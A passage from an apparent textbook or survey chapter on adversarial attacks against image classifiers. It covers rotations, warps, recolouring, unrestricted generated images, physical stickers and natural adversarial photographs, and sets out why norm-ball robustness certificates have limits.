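Rotations and large colour shifts defeat adversarially trained classifiers almost as thoroughly as ordinary ones, but training on a norm ball gives some protection against milder changes. These semantic attacks change many pixel values by a lot but leave the object recognisable. The attacker chooses anywhere from two numbers, for a shift in hue and saturation, to about 49,000, for the most flexible recolouring, and how many there are affects which search methods work.

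### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let the attacker rotate an image by up to 30° either way and shift it by about 10% of its size in each direction. That is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + s, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + t$$

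and black fills the empty corners. The attacker chooses only the angle θ and the two shifts, s and t. One search method took 200 gradient steps, as in PGD, but on these three numbers instead of the pixels. Another tried ten random settings and kept the worst for the classifier. The third tried every point on a grid of 31 angles and 5 × 5 shifts, 775 settings in all. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

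| Network | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient steps | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On the standard CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random guess. PGD works well inside a norm ball because the local maxima of the loss there are about equally high. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many local maxima that were much too low to fool the classifier. On MNIST they also found large flat regions, where the gradient gives no useful direction. But the attacker has only three numbers to choose, so they can search a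 grid of possible values, which would be infeasible for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Grid search also needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works as a black-box attack. It can still miss a bad angle between two grid points, so even the last column is only an upper bound on robustness.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks barely improved accuracy on the grid of rotations and shifts for CIFAR-10, and reduced it for MNIST. The MNIST drop came from shifts. On a grid of shifts alone, the standard network kept 89.8% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one only 34.1%, while on rotations alone both kept 71% or 72%. Networks can learn to handle these transformations, since training on rotated and shifted images raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 59% and 71%.

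Engstrom and colleagues assumed that images look similar to a person after small rotations and shifts, but did not test whether people still recognise them. The assumption is plausible, although tilted objects and black corners can look odd. They also checked that the attack wasn't succeeding by pushing part of the object out of the frame. With a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network trained on such images still fell from 91.8% to 6.6%.

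### Warps

A warp moves each pixel separately. In the attack called stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, introduced, every pixel p of the new image takes its colour from a point in the original that lies (Δu, Δv) away, blending the four nearest pixels if the point falls between them. That gives the attacker two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 on CIFAR-10. The attack minimises

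$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \tau \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{\left(\Delta u_p - \Delta u_q\right)^2 + \left(\Delta v_p - \Delta v_q\right)^2}$$

where the first term is small when the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, and N(p) contains the neighbours of p. The second term penalises neighbouring pixels for moving differently, which keeps the distortion smooth. There is no limit on the ℓp norm of the change. Gradients work well here, unlike with rotations. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that such attacks mostly rearrange pixels within particular regions instead of moving the whole shape, so they test something different from a rotation.

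The stAdv attack made two undefended CIFAR-10 networks give the attacker's chosen wrong label for about 99% of images. Its reported success rate against adversarially trained versions was 30% to 49%, but Xiao and colleagues appear to have generated these images using the undefended networks and then tested them on the adversarially trained ones. Attacking the trained network directly is more effective. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, ran stAdv directly on an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network and cut its accuracy from 84.8% to 16.0%.

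Ninety-three people saw photographs next to their warped versions for two seconds and picked the more realistic one. They chose the warped version 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But these warps targeted an undefended ImageNet network, and fooling a robust one may require more visible distortion.

### Colours and textures

The simplest colour attack adds one constant to every pixel's hue (its position on the colour wheel) and a second constant to every pixel's saturation (its colourfulness). It leaves each pixel's "value", the largest of its red, green and blue components, unchanged. The resulting change can be the largest possible in the ℓ∞ norm. For example, turning pure red, (1, 0, 0), into pure green, (0, 1, 0), moves two components across their whole range.

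In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) tried up to 1,000 random shifts in hue and saturation per image, starting with tiny saturation shifts and gradually allowing larger ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 5.7% for an undefended network, and from 87.3% to 8.4% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. For more than 14% of images, the first try fooled the undefended network. They argue that the objects stay recognisable because people name things by shape more than by colour, but they didn't test this on people.

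Laidlaw and Feizi allow much more varied recolouring within tighter limits. An ordinary norm-bounded attack can change each pixel independently. Their functional attack has to apply one function h to the colour of every pixel:

$$(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \;\rightarrow\; (h(x_1), \ldots, h(x_n))$$

ReColorAdv changes an image by mapping each old colour to a new one, so two pixels of the same colour stay the same colour as each other. This preserves edges and shading, which lets the attacker make larger changes before people notice them. The attack stores new colours for a grid of 16 × 32 × 32 old ones and interpolates between them, with a penalty that keeps similar colours changing in similar ways. Each red, green and blue value may move by up to 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is three times the usual ℓ∞ radius. A stronger version uses CIELUV, a colour system in which distances better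 match the colour differences people see.

The CIELUV version of the attack cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0%. Converting all images to greyscale before classification left accuracy at only 4.1%, because the attack can still change brightness. Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of a neural network, to judge how visible the changes were, and ran no human study.

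Functional and norm-bounded attacks can also be combined to produce images that neither could produce alone. Suppose two pixels both have brightness 1, the functional attack can darken the whole image by up to 10%, and the norm-bounded attack can change any value by up to 0.03. Darkening both pixels by 10% and then raising the first by 0.03 gives (0.93, 0.9). The functional attack can't do this alone because it keeps the two pixels equal, and the norm-bounded attack can't lower either pixel below 0.97.

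Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, try to keep colours plausible by using a network that colourises black-and-white photographs from a few colour hints. Their attack, cAdv, searches over the hints and their positions. It keeps the original colours where the colourising network is confident, such as on a grey road, and changes them where many colours would look natural, such as on an umbrella. When they dropped these restrictions, the attack turned the road behind a car blue, and the classifier labelled the picture as a tench, a fish that often appears against blue in ImageNet photographs. A second attack, tAdv, adds texture from a photograph of the target class, preferably one that the network already treats as similar.

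cAdv and tAdv each made three undefended networks give the attacker's chosen wrong label to 98% to 100% of images from ten ImageNet classes. The largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.43 to 0.49 for cAdv and 0.20 to 0.32 for tAdv, compared with about 0.05 for ordinary attacks. In three-second comparisons with the originals, people chose cAdv's images as the more realistic 43% to 48% of the time and tAdv's 41% to 43% of the time. They chose images from an ordinary noise attack with a largest change of 0.35 only 33% of the time, so people tolerate a large change better when it follows the structure of the picture.

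### Colour attacks on a robust ImageNet network

Modest recolouring may be enough to fool an undefended network. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran colour attacks directly on a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at ℓ∞ radius 4/255. They used 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed a single labelled object and were correctly classified by the network. One of the attacks, from *Natural Color Fool* (2022), recolours each region using a library of realistic colours for that kind of object, then refines the result with gradients.

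People rated the successful images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), mixed with unaltered photographs:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The hue shift was far less successful here than on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which it caused to misclassify about 90% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. The two experiments differ in image size, network and choice of images, so the reason isn't clear. Robustness to colour shifts evidently varies a lot among ℓ∞-trained networks, so the success rate on one is weak evidence about the rate on another.

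The ratings also show that these changes are easier to see than previously thought. On average, raters scored cAdv's images close to "definitely modified", although people in the earlier study could barely tell them from the originals. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the attack may need more obvious changes to fool a robust network, and that earlier papers may have shown flattering examples. The two studies also used different procedures. In the newer one, raters had to pass a colour-vision test and a practice round on spotting edited photographs, and they judged one image at a time.

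Three attacks that edit photographs with diffusion models had success rates of 8% to 45%, and people noticed those edits too. Across all six attacks, 346 people took part, and no attack's images were rated within 0.2 points of real photographs, the margin the study counted as equivalent. However, the raters did not have to name the object. A lizard with patches of red may look clearly edited but still be easy to recognise, which would be enough for an attacker who doesn't need to hide the editing.

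### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance offers a way to limit an attack without counting small movements as large changes. It treats an image as a heap of brightness with a total mass of 1, and measures the cheapest way of rearranging one heap into another:

$$W(x, x') = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

Here Π_ij is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and C_ij is the distance between the two pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its brightness in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its brightness in x′.

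Shifting the earlier picture of black and white stripes by one pixel produced the largest possible ℓ2 change, but the Wasserstein distance is only 1 because all of the brightness moves by one pixel. Moving a small bright dot on a black background by two pixels instead of one doubles the Wasserstein distance but may leave the ℓ2 distance unchanged. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that for common image changes, too, the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while the ℓ2 distance does not.

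Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, adapted PGD to the Wasserstein distance. After each step, the attack has to return the image to the Wasserstein ball. This is a large optimisation problem, so they solve it approximately with a fast iterative method. At radius 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the brightness by one pixel, or 1% by ten pixels. That radius is a tenth of what the stripe shift needs, but the attack still cut the accuracy of undefended CIFAR-10 networks to 3%. Adversarial training against the same attack raised this to 76%.

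The 76% figure is probably too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found that the approximate step leaves images well inside the ball, so the attack uses only part of the perturbation it is allowed. The figure is also for a network trained against Wasserstein attacks, so it can't be used to judge one trained on an ℓp ball.

### How far norm-ball robustness carries over

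None of the networks in the rotation, warp and colour experiments issued certificates, and their failures don't establish how a smoothed or Lipschitz network would do. A norm-ball certificate usually leaves the question open too. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by ReColorAdv's limit of 0.1 makes an ℓ2 change of 5.5, well beyond the cap of about 3.8 for smoothing with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 votes. The Shadow Attack of Ghiasi and colleagues did fool certified networks with large, smooth changes in brightness, though this is not a test of rotations or hue shifts. (Certificates for such transformations need a different construction.)

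For adversarially trained networks, Laidlaw and Feizi made the most direct comparison. They trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 against different attacks and then attacked each one directly. The table also includes a network trained with TRADES, another defence against norm-bounded changes. That network has a different design (a WideResNet), which may account for part of its advantage. The figures are accuracy in per cent:

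| Trained against | No attack | Recolouring, RGB | Recolouring, CIELUV | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Warp | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes | 84.8 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| ℓ∞ changes (TRADES) | 84.4 | 81.3 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 43.5 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Warps | 82.7 | 16.9 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |

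"All three" combines CIELUV recolouring, a warp and an ℓ∞ change. Training on the ℓ∞ ball helped a great deal against recolouring, even more than training on recolouring did. It also helped somewhat against warps, where TRADES did as well as the network trained on warps. But networks trained on recolouring or warps remained almost defenceless against ℓ∞ changes.

Laidlaw and Feizi attribute the link between ℓ∞ changes and recolouring to both changing pixels in place, whereas a warp moves content from one pixel to another. The size of the change probably matters too. ReColorAdv's limit is about three times the training radius. A hue shift also changes pixels in place, but it can move a value across its whole range, and it reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 8.4%. All these networks might do worse against a better search, as the weak gradient attacks on rotations show.

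An attack's success against an adversarially trained network also depends on the kind of change it makes. Bhattad and colleagues created adversarial images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on two larger networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. The texture attack fooled the ordinary network on 11% to 22% of images and the adversarially trained one on only 2% to 7%. The recolouring attack worked about equally well on both, fooling the ordinary network on 7% to 17% of images and the adversarially trained one on 10% to 19%. Recolouring makes smooth changes across each object, whereas the texture attack adds fine detail, which is closer to the noise that adversarial training teaches a network to resist.

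## What if the attacker need not make a small change to a given image?

An attacker who can submit any image can bypass norm-ball certificates altogether, because a new picture of the same kind of object will almost never fall inside one of the certified balls around the test images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, estimated how little of the space of images those balls cover. They assumed 229×229 pixels with one of 256 values each, 40,152 ImageNet test images, and a radius of 16 brightness steps, which leaves about 32 possible values per pixel. The balls then contain at most this share of all images:

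$$\frac{40{,}152 \times 32^{229^2}}{256^{229^2}} \approx 10^{-47{,}354}$$

The paper gives an exponent of −4,494, which does not match its formula. The figure exaggerates the practical gap, since nearly all the images outside the balls are meaningless noise. But two photographs of the same bird, taken a second apart, can easily differ by more than 16 steps at some pixel.

A running system can certify the new image itself, but the certified label may be wrong.

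New images also make attacks harder to evaluate. They cannot inherit a label from an original, so somebody has to look at each one and decide what it shows. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, build this into their definition. If O is the set of images that look realistic to people and o(x) is the label people give, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

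$$\{x \in O : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

### Searching a generator for mistakes

Song and colleagues made their images with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One part of a GAN, the generator, turns a list of random numbers z into an image, while a second part learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their generator g(z, y) also takes a label y, so it can draw a 7 on request. The attack leaves the generator alone and adjusts z until the classifier makes a mistake, by minimising

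$$-\log p_f(y' \mid g(z,y)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\right) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log p_c(y \mid g(z,y))$$

The first term is small when the target classifier f gives the wrong label y′. The second keeps z near a random starting point z⁰, so that the search does not end at the same image every time. The third is small when another classifier c, trained together with the generator, still classifies the image as y.

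Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then labelled each image, and the majority vote counted as the correct label. Workers could also answer that an image was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

The team attacked two MNIST classifiers with deterministic certificates at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. For each classifier it generated 1,000 misclassified images per digit. For comparison, it also ran PGD with the radius raised to 0.31 and 0.2, at which PGD succeeded about as often. Other workers saw an attacked image next to a real one and had to pick out the fake, so 50% would mean guessing. All figures are percentages:

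| Certified classifier | Images that any attack within radius 0.1 could fool | Generated images that people gave the intended label | Fakes spotted, generated | Fakes spotted, large PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | at most 35.0 | 86.6 | 76.8 | 92.9 |
| Kolter and Wong | at most 5.8 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 87.6 |

The first two columns of figures measure different things. The team kept only generated images that the classifier got wrong, and 88.8% is the share of those in which people saw the intended digit. It does not measure how hard such images are to find. The digit 1 was by far the least reliable, with only 48.3% and 57.3% of its images passing the vote. People also spotted about three in four of the fakes, though that matters only to an attacker who has to hide the forgery.

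Adversarial training did not stop the attack either. Norm-bounded attacks had succeeded at most 10.4% of the time against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, while the generated images succeeded 85.2% of the time.

Song and colleagues tested other MNIST classifiers on the images that had fooled the Mądry network and passed the human vote. Two networks without a defence classified 95.1% and 92.7% of them correctly, while the two certified networks managed only 77.1% and 84.3%. The certified networks scored 95.8% and 98.2% on ordinary digits, so training for provable robustness to small changes may have made them worse at reading unusual handwriting.

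A defender can learn to handle the images that one fixed generator produces. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) reports that adversarial training quickly stops Song and colleagues' attack for this reason. The paper's own attack keeps training the generator against the current classifier, and adversarial training did not stop it.

### Diffusion models and the measurement of realism

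Diffusion models make better pictures than GANs, and an attacker can intervene at any of their many denoising steps. AdvDiff, an attack from 2024, steers each step in the direction

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid y) \;+\; s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p_f(y' \mid x_t)$$

where x_t is the unfinished image. The first term pulls it towards a picture of class y, and the second, with strength s, towards an image that the classifier labels y′. *ScoreAdv* (2025) likewise adds adversarial guidance at each denoising step.

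Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, argue that this mostly produces the old kind of adversarial example, because the easiest way to satisfy both terms is to draw a normal picture of y and add a faint pattern that fools the classifier. Images made with and without the second term differ very little. NatADiff therefore weakens such patterns by averaging the classifier's response over transformed copies of the image. It also steers the diffusion model towards pictures that combine features of both classes. The idea of combining features comes from mistakes on real photographs, where classifiers often rely on context. For example, a network that associates sharks with the ocean may fail on a shark lying on sand. NatADiff's images fooled the attacked classifier about as often as those from earlier methods, and fooled other classifiers much more often.

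Collins and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a neural network's features across two collections of images. By this measure, NatADiff's images were closer than those from plain classifier guidance to real photographs that classifiers get wrong. But FID describes whole collections and cannot show whether people would agree on the label of any one picture, which is a serious gap because NatADiff deliberately mixes two classes.

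Automated scores can also disagree with people about realism. Fazlija and colleagues compared their human ratings, where +2 is the most realistic score and −2 the least, with a Fréchet distance computed from a newer network's features. The table shows their three diffusion attacks and, for contrast, the recolouring attack Natural Color Fool:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
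|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 696 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 793 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1,865 |

The automated ranking is the exact reverse of the human one. Sample size may be part of the reason. Fréchet distances tend to be higher for small collections, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with about 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. OpenAI's GPT-4o was not a reliable substitute for people either. It gave negative ratings to about 90% of the images from the colour attacks but only 29% of AdvPP's.

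A realistic image may also lack a clear label. ACA's outputs are practically new pictures that only vaguely resemble the original, so it is a strong assumption that they keep its label.

Attackers can also change the text prompt given to an image generator. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts over eight generations, keeping combinations that misled a classifier, such as green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. CLIP, a family of models that classify a picture by matching it with text, correctly classified only 38.25% of the resulting animal pictures, choosing from ten animals. The search used CLIP's similarity score to keep each picture close to its intended class. This is a weak check because CLIP was also among the models tested.

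*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) adds an artificial word to the prompt and adjusts the prompt's encoding until a disease classifier fails on the reconstructed X-ray. Only a radiologist can judge whether the disease is still visible, so a vote among online workers would not be useful here.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown and colleagues proposed a public contest with no limit on the attacker's images. They chose a very easy task, telling birds from bicycles, so that the correct answer would be beyond dispute. An image counted only if at least three human judges all agreed that it definitely showed one and definitely not the other. The object also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture.

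A defending model could label an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It had to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly, so it could not abstain on everything, but it could abstain on any image an attacker sent. A single confident error on a valid image would break the defence. Attackers would get the model's code and parameters, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

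This is a very different standard from certified accuracy. A classifier with 70% certified accuracy would be among the best in the field, but a model that made one mistake on a million attacked images would lose the contest. Abstention helps the defender, however, because the model does not have to recognise an unusual bird as long as it does not label it a bicycle.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: a grid search over rotations and shifts, an ℓ∞ attack called SPSA, and an ℓ2 attack called the boundary attack. The scoreboard of Google's *unrestricted adversarial examples* project gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the 80% of images about which it was most confident:

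| Defence | Date | Clean | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet network | September 2018 | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADES | January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Adversarial training by Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A perfect score here is weak evidence of robustness, as Brown and colleagues had warned. They wrote a three-line "defence" that stopped both norm-bounded attacks by adding random noise to the image and reporting only the winning label, without its score. SPSA estimates a gradient from small changes in the scores, so it could not work without them. The boundary attack follows the boundary where the label changes, which the noise kept moving. An attacker who knew about either trick could work around it.

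After the perfect score, Google announced that it was checking the result and preparing to launch the full contest. In November 2025, almost six years later, the project page still listed the contest as not yet begun, so it apparently never took place. Nobody knows how long the best warm-up defence would have held up against unrestricted images.

### Stickers and patches

Attackers can also change the scene in front of the camera. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a classifier output the attacker's chosen label wherever the pattern appears in the scene. In the best-known demonstration, by Brown, Mané and colleagues in 2017, a patch placed next to a banana caused a classifier to label the image "toaster", although people can see the patch and still recognize the banana.

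A patch changes a small area by a lot, which puts it far outside the usual norm balls. If it covers 5% of a 224×224 colour photograph and shifts the values there by 0.5 each, the change has an ℓ2 length of about 43, more than ten times the cap on smoothing certificates at σ = 1.0. (Some certificates are designed for patches.)

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real stop signs. A physical attack has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, and it cannot alter the background. Their method looks for one change δ that works across many pictures x_i of the sign:

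$$\min_\delta \;\; \lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[L\left(\theta,\; x_i + T_i(M\delta),\; y'\right)\right]$$

The mask M confines the change to chosen parts of the sign. NPS, a non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. T_i moves and rotates the change to match the sign in picture i. The last term is small when the classifier gives the attacker's label y′. The pictures include photographs taken under varied conditions, as well as cropped, brightened and shifted copies.

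To choose where to put the stickers, the team first computed a change that could cover the whole sign, penalising its ℓ1 norm to concentrate it on the most vulnerable spots. They then computed the final pattern for those spots only, in shapes that resemble graffiti.

The targets were two undefended networks that the team trained itself, one on American road signs (91% accurate on its test set) and one on German signs (95.7%). The team photographed the altered signs from various distances and angles in a stationary test, and then filmed them from a car driving towards them. The table gives the share of images that received the attacker's label, which for the American network was "Speed Limit 45":

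| Attack | Network | Stationary photographs | Video frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster over the whole sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

In another test, one sticker on a microwave oven made a standard ImageNet classifier label it a phone.

These networks received pictures already cropped to the sign. A car first has to find the sign in a whole scene, which is the job of an object detector, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which altered signs posed no danger to detectors. Eykholt and colleagues, however, later extended their method to attack a detector called YOLO. (Whether anyone would attack a car this way is a separate question.)

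Some stickers work without optimisation. CLIP-style models recognise text in images, so a handwritten label with the wrong word can mislead them. Jia and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs of objects with such labels. Versions of CLIP that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist norm-bounded attacks classified only 31.6% of the photographs correctly, fewer than the standard versions did.

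### Unaltered photographs

An attacker may not need to alter an image at all. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary photographs that classifiers get wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, mainly from the nature site iNaturalist and the photo site Flickr. They discarded every picture that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they shortlisted at most 15 pictures with the same confusion between classes. Graduate students then picked clear pictures of a single object from the shortlist. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 passed the filter and 80 were chosen by the students.

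ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 photographs. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.17% of them right, although ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on the usual ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A is about 90%. Many of the errors seem to come from relying on context and texture. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. One network labelled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

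Training against norm-bounded attacks did not help. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 1.68%, though both scores are too close to zero for the difference to mean much. The robust versions of CLIP that Jia and colleagues tested offer a clearer comparison. They averaged 34.17% on ImageNet-A, less than standard CLIP, but had comparable accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

Bigger models and more training data, by contrast, have nearly closed the gap to human performance. The best network in the original paper reached 28.2%. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that 801 of 962 models still scored below 30%, but that scores rose quickly once a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy passed 80%. These are some recent results, from *DINOv3* (2025) and *IronViT* (2026). In the first kind of test, researchers train a simple classifier on top of the model's features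 using ImageNet. In the second, the model matches pictures to class names without such training:

| Model | Trained classifier on top, 2025 | Matching to class names, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder (PE-Core) | 89.0% | 90.2% |
| DINOv3 | 86.9% | – |
| SigLIP 2 | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| IronViT (hybrid version) | – | 79.9% |

(The two columns use different sizes of PE-Core and SigLIP 2.) The best scores match the human estimate, and some of the remaining errors may be due to unclear pictures or wrong labels. These models learned from huge collections of images, many from the web, which may include some of the test photographs.

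The scores also understate what an attacker could achieve, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs to fool ResNet-50, not the models in the table. An attacker could run the same filter against a current model. They would probably have to search many more photographs than Hendrycks and colleagues did for the dragonflies, but one clear mistake would be enough under the contest's rules.

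## Can a norm ball contain images whose correct label differs?

If a norm ball is too large, it contains images whose correct label differs from that of the image at its centre. A certificate for such a ball proves that the classifier misclassifies those images. Enlarging the balls to include rotations or new photographs would make this problem worse.

### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

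Let O(x) be the label that people give an image x, and suppose the classifier f labels x correctly. A changed image x′ can then reveal either of two errors:

- A sensitivity error, where f(x′) ≠ f(x) although O(x′) = O(x). The label changes when it should stay the same.
- An invariance error, where f(x′) = f(x) although O(x′) ≠ O(x). The label stays the same when it should change.

Attacks such as PGD search only for sensitivity errors, because they count every change in the model's prediction inside the ball as a mistake. A classifier that labels every image "truck" has no sensitivity errors, but it makes an invariance error whenever someone alters an image of a truck so that it shows something else.

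*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses an artificial task to show that a nearly perfect classifier can miss a change in the correct label and can also change its answer when the correct label stays the same. The inputs are points in 500 dimensions, each on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, which hardly matters on ordinary test points. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer will stay the same. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the other 490 coordinates and enlarge the ignored ten to compensate, which changes the classifier's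 answer even though the point stays on the outer sphere.

### Why no radius rules out both

Suppose an image has a single pixel, and people call it "dark" below brightness 0.5 and "light" above. A dark image at 0.3 and a light one at 0.7 are 0.4 apart. A ball of radius 0.3 runs from 0 to 0.6 around the dark image and from 0.4 to 1 around the light one. The balls overlap because the radius is more than half the distance between the images, so no classifier can have correct certificates for both. A classifier with a correct certificate for the dark image labels everything up to 0.6 dark, which is wrong between 0.5 and 0.6.

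Goodfellow lists two real MNIST images, a 7 and a 9, that are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 norm, so no classifier can correctly certify both at any radius above 1.605.

In the one-pixel example, reducing the radius to 0.2 solves the problem. But suppose the image also has a background pixel that does not affect the correct label. An attacker can change the background from black to white, which a certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2 does not cover. A radius of 1 would cover it, but that ball also contains light images.

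Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this argument in general form. For each image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : O(x+\delta) \text{ is a different class}\}$$

If a correct certificate has a radius larger than ε*, the classifier must make an invariance error. With a smaller radius, the ball leaves out any image that shows the same thing as x but lies further away than ε*, so sensitivity errors are still possible on those images. Ruling out both kinds of error requires a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. ℓp norms do not do this. For example, a ball large enough to cover the one-pixel shift of the striped picture contains every image.

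Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a suitable distance is as hard as the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and giving the image the label of the nearest example.

This limits what norm balls can guarantee, not how good a classifier can be. A classifier that always agreed with people would make neither kind of error, but the region where its label is constant would not be a ball.

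### Grey digits that fool certified networks

At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which is enough to fade one digit and draw parts of another in grey. Some MNIST classifiers get their robustness by first turning every value below 0.5 black and every value above it white, which erases the grey strokes. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after this step.

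Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program to make images that stay within a norm ball but have a different correct label. For each of 100 random test digits, it searched the training images of other digits for a close match, allowing small rotations, shifts, slants and changes of size. It then changed the value of every pixel in the test image towards that of the match, by at most 0.3 or 0.4. An ℓ0 version copied only some groups of strongly differing pixels, using a GAN to determine which groups were enough to produce the new digit. It changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A member of the team also edited 50 test digits by hand.

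Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit:

| Change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% and 21% are probably a little too high. Jacobsen and colleagues reported the same experiment a year earlier and gave 48% and 14% in their text. The 48% also fits the counts in both papers, where people kept the original digit for 34 of the 100 images and did not agree on 18, leaving 48.

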